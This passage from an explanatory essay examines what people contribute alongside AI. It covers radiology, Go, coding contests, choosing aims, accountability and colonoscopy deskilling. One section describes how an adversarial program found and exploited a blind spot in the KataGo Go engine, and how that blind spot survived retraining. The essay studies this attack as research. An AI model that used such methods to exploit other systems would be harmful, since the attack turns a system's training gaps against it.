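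Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, but that alone would not have made their decisions worse, because they would still have adjusted in the right direction. They also treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own judgement, although both were based on the same X-rays.

Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in those who have it. A patient with the shadow then has about a 31% chance of being ill, because odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9. An AI that takes the shadow into account gives this 31%. If a radiologist then treats the shadow as new evidence, they multiply the odds by four again and arrive at 64%. They are less likely to double-count a fever or a recent operation, because the X-ray doesn't show it.

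The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Even an ideal combination of the two would have had an 88% chance of ranking a diseased case above a healthy one, only slightly better than the AI's 85%.

The five specialists also had the clinical history, which may have favoured radiologists who had it too. More importantly, the AI lacked the history because privacy rules and practical difficulties make such records hard to use for training. The radiologists' advantage therefore came from access to data, and a hospital could remove much of that advantage by giving a newer model the patient's notes.

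Later work supports parts of this result. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) re-analysed the same radiologists' answers on 15 findings, whereas the original paper had concentrated on two. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it, or about one fewer mistake in 190 assessments. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more from the AI. Because it uses the same data, the re-analysis is not an independent replication. A separate experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people give AI advice too little weight.

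People may rely on AI more as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 real scans for blood clots in the lungs. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, which is some evidence against serious harm, but the disagreements may have affected too few patients for a difference in mortality to be detectable.

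### Unfamiliar situations

An AI system can fail badly in situations unlike those in its training data. A person who recognises such a failure can overrule the AI system they are using, or exploit the same weakness in a rival's system.

The clearest example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to defeat KataGo, a leading Go engine. The program learned to build a small group of stones, lure KataGo into forming a ring around it, and then surround and capture the ring.

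In 2023 one of the researchers, a strong amateur, used this strategy in person to beat KataGo and another engine at settings where even top professionals normally lose. The researcher also won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on a public Go server, and beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

KataGo probably failed because it had learned mainly by playing against copies of itself, and such rings rarely came up in those games. Its neural network was therefore trained on few examples of them and rated a doomed ring as safe. Looking further ahead helped little, because the engine used the same network to evaluate the positions it reached. People can handle these positions easily.

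The player won without computer help during the games, but a program had already found the weakness, and the player only had to understand the strategy and carry it out. The victory is therefore poor evidence that unassisted people can outwit AI.

KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the attacks to its training. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that researchers retrained their attacking program, which then won 65% of games against an improved version from December 2023. Another attacking program won 56% against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined about 65,000 positions per move. These win rates are lower than those of the original attack, so the defences made the weakness harder to exploit but did not remove it.

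Recent programming contests suggest that people also can't be relied on to beat AI on problems that nobody has seen before. In the heuristic division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo, contestants write programs to score as high as they can on an open-ended task. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, won in 2025 after ten hours. His score was about 9.5% higher than that of an OpenAI system, according to Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions?* The system came second, ahead of all the other human finalists (heise online's *AI loses in coding duel*). Sakana AI later reported that its agent had won another AtCoder heuristic contest, against 804 people, using $1,300 of computing.

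By the 2026 finals, the contest was no longer close. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system won easily, even though the organisers chose a heuristic problem that they thought would suit people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match its score. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) had advertised an extra 600,000 yen for anyone who beat the AI and came first.

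The next day, the system solved all five problems in the algorithmic division, where answers must be exact. It scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human (The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026)). Two of the problems it solved had defeated all 12 human finalists. OpenAI sponsored the event, but its system had no internet access and needed about three hours for one of the hardest problems, so it was probably not just recalling known solutions.

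These contests compare unassisted people with AI alone, so they don't show whether Dębiak could have improved the system's answers. They show that people can now lose to AI even on unfamiliar problems when a computer can score each attempt. People may keep an advantage for longer when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer worked. But unfamiliar problems are hard for people too, as they were for the human staff in the Air Force's third planning trial.

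### Choosing the aim

An adviser can rank options only once someone has settled what counts as success. Agarwal and colleagues use a simple model of this choice. If p is the chance that a patient has a disease, a doctor should order treatment or further tests when:

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed disease

Suppose the AI estimates a 20% chance that a patient has a disease, which is odds of 0.25. A doctor who considers a missed disease nine times as bad as a false alarm should act, because the odds exceed that doctor's threshold of 1/9, or about 0.11. A doctor who considers it three times as bad should not act, because the threshold is then 1/3, or about 0.33. A more accurate estimate of the probability would not settle their disagreement about how much worse a missed disease is than a false alarm.

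An AI could infer how a doctor weighs these downsides from the doctor's earlier decisions and then apply the same weights consistently. But it would also copy choices that the doctor now regrets, and earlier decisions may help little when a new treatment creates a different trade-off.

A system can also do well on a measure that only partly reflects what people want. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading work. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm. People have to decide how much unnecessary treatment is acceptable for each death that screening prevents.

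Some trade-offs are harder to reduce to a score. Suppose a government can end a war now by abandoning an ally, or fight on for a better peace. An AI adviser can estimate deaths, costs and territory under each plan. It could also include a penalty for breaking a promise, but its ranking of the plans would then depend on the size of that penalty. Citizens who agree on all the forecasts may still disagree about how large the penalty should be.

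Choosing aims gives people a lasting role, but not necessarily in every decision. A hospital committee could set a threshold once and let an AI apply it to a million scans. The ability to choose aims also isn't a competitive advantage. A firm whose owners accept slower growth to protect jobs may get what they want and still lose customers to a rival that pursues only growth. People can also gradually give up this role if they let an AI frame the trade-offs and suggest which aims are reasonable.

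### Responsibility and consent

People affected by a decision may want someone who can explain it, change it and suffer consequences for it. A court can question a doctor, a regulator can withdraw the doctor's licence, and voters can remove a minister. Sánchez contrasts the licensed clinician, who is accountable by name, with an AI system, for which responsibility is spread among developers, the organisations that install it and the staff who use it. After the strike on the school in Minab, for instance, Palantir said it was not responsible for the data behind the target.

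Human judgement can provide accountability even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose an AI alone makes the right decision on 95 of 100 loan applications, and an AI-assisted loan officer on 93. A country could still require the officer, accepting two more mistakes per hundred so that applicants can argue their case to someone with the power to change the decision.

Consent can matter in the same way. Citizens may accept a tax they dislike because they could vote against the government that proposed it, but they may not accept the same tax from an AI system they had no part in choosing. Allies may want a promise from a leader who will suffer politically for breaking it. Customers and voters may also prefer to deal with a person. In the survey of British and American adults, respondents penalised campaigns for using AI to contact them.

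But these preferences and rules can change. Agarwal and colleagues note that US regulators have typically approved medical AI only to support clinicians. One exception, described by Sánchez, is a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its result. It met the regulator's targets in a trial of 900 people. A legislature could also make a company liable for its AI's decisions, so that nobody would need to approve each one.

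Personal responsibility can weaken human judgement. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that experts may find it safer to agree with an AI than to defend overruling it. Competition can also weaken accountability, because a country's courts cannot require an enemy's army to use human decision-makers.

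### Losing and gaining skill

People need to be able to do the work themselves to catch an AI's mistakes or carry on when it fails. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors lose this ability when they use AI regularly. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor inspects the bowel. From then on, the date of each colonoscopy determined whether the software was on.

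The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the change and 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

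In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI. That was about 3 points higher than the rate without AI in the same period, but no higher than the doctors' earlier rate without it. If the loss of skill is real, experiments can exaggerate the benefit of AI when their "unassisted" participants use it on other days.

However, the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They adjusted for differences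 such as patients' age and sex, but could not rule out the influence of others.

In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that the doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors describe the study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

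A newer study found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
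|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. The Polish study measured doctors' unaided work while they were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Their own study could have missed a modest change, partly because three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. They also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection did not decline after AI arrived, although doctors may improve over three years anyway.

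Go players seem to have improved by studying AI. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. The players' decisions improved after superhuman engines appeared, and they more often tried moves nobody had played before. An AI also rated the moves, so part of the improvement may come from players memorising what engines recommend.

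The difference between Go and colonoscopy may lie in how people use the AI. Go players can study with an engine between games, but they have to find their own moves in tournaments. A doctor whose screen marks each growth gets less practice at searching for them. In an experiment that both colonoscopy papers cite, doctors' eyes moved less when the software was on. An organisation that wants its staff to keep their skills could therefore have them decide some cases unaided and compare their answers with the AI's afterwards. This takes time, and a competitor that expects its AI to keep working has little immediate reason to do it.

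### Which contributions are likely to last

These judgements assume that AI keeps improving and that organisations can give it more of their data:

| Human contribution | Likely to last? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Private information | Partly | Organisations can give AI their written records, but some facts come from private conversations or are too sensitive to share. |
| Solving new problems with a clear score | No | At AtCoder, AI went from a close second place to an easy win in one year. |
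| Finding an AI's blind spots | For a while, with computer help | Retraining made the weakness in KataGo harder to exploit but had not removed it by 2024. Other AI systems may become better than people at finding such weaknesses. |
| Choosing aims | Yes, but it may need few people | Better predictions don't settle what to value, but one choice of aims can guide a million decisions. |
| Responsibility and consent | As long as laws or the public demand them | Their value doesn't depend on a person being more accurate, but governments can change the rules, and some rivals may not be bound by them. |
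| Unaided skill | Only with regular practice | AI can take over the work that keeps people skilled. The skill remains useful wherever the AI can fail or a supplier can cut off access. |
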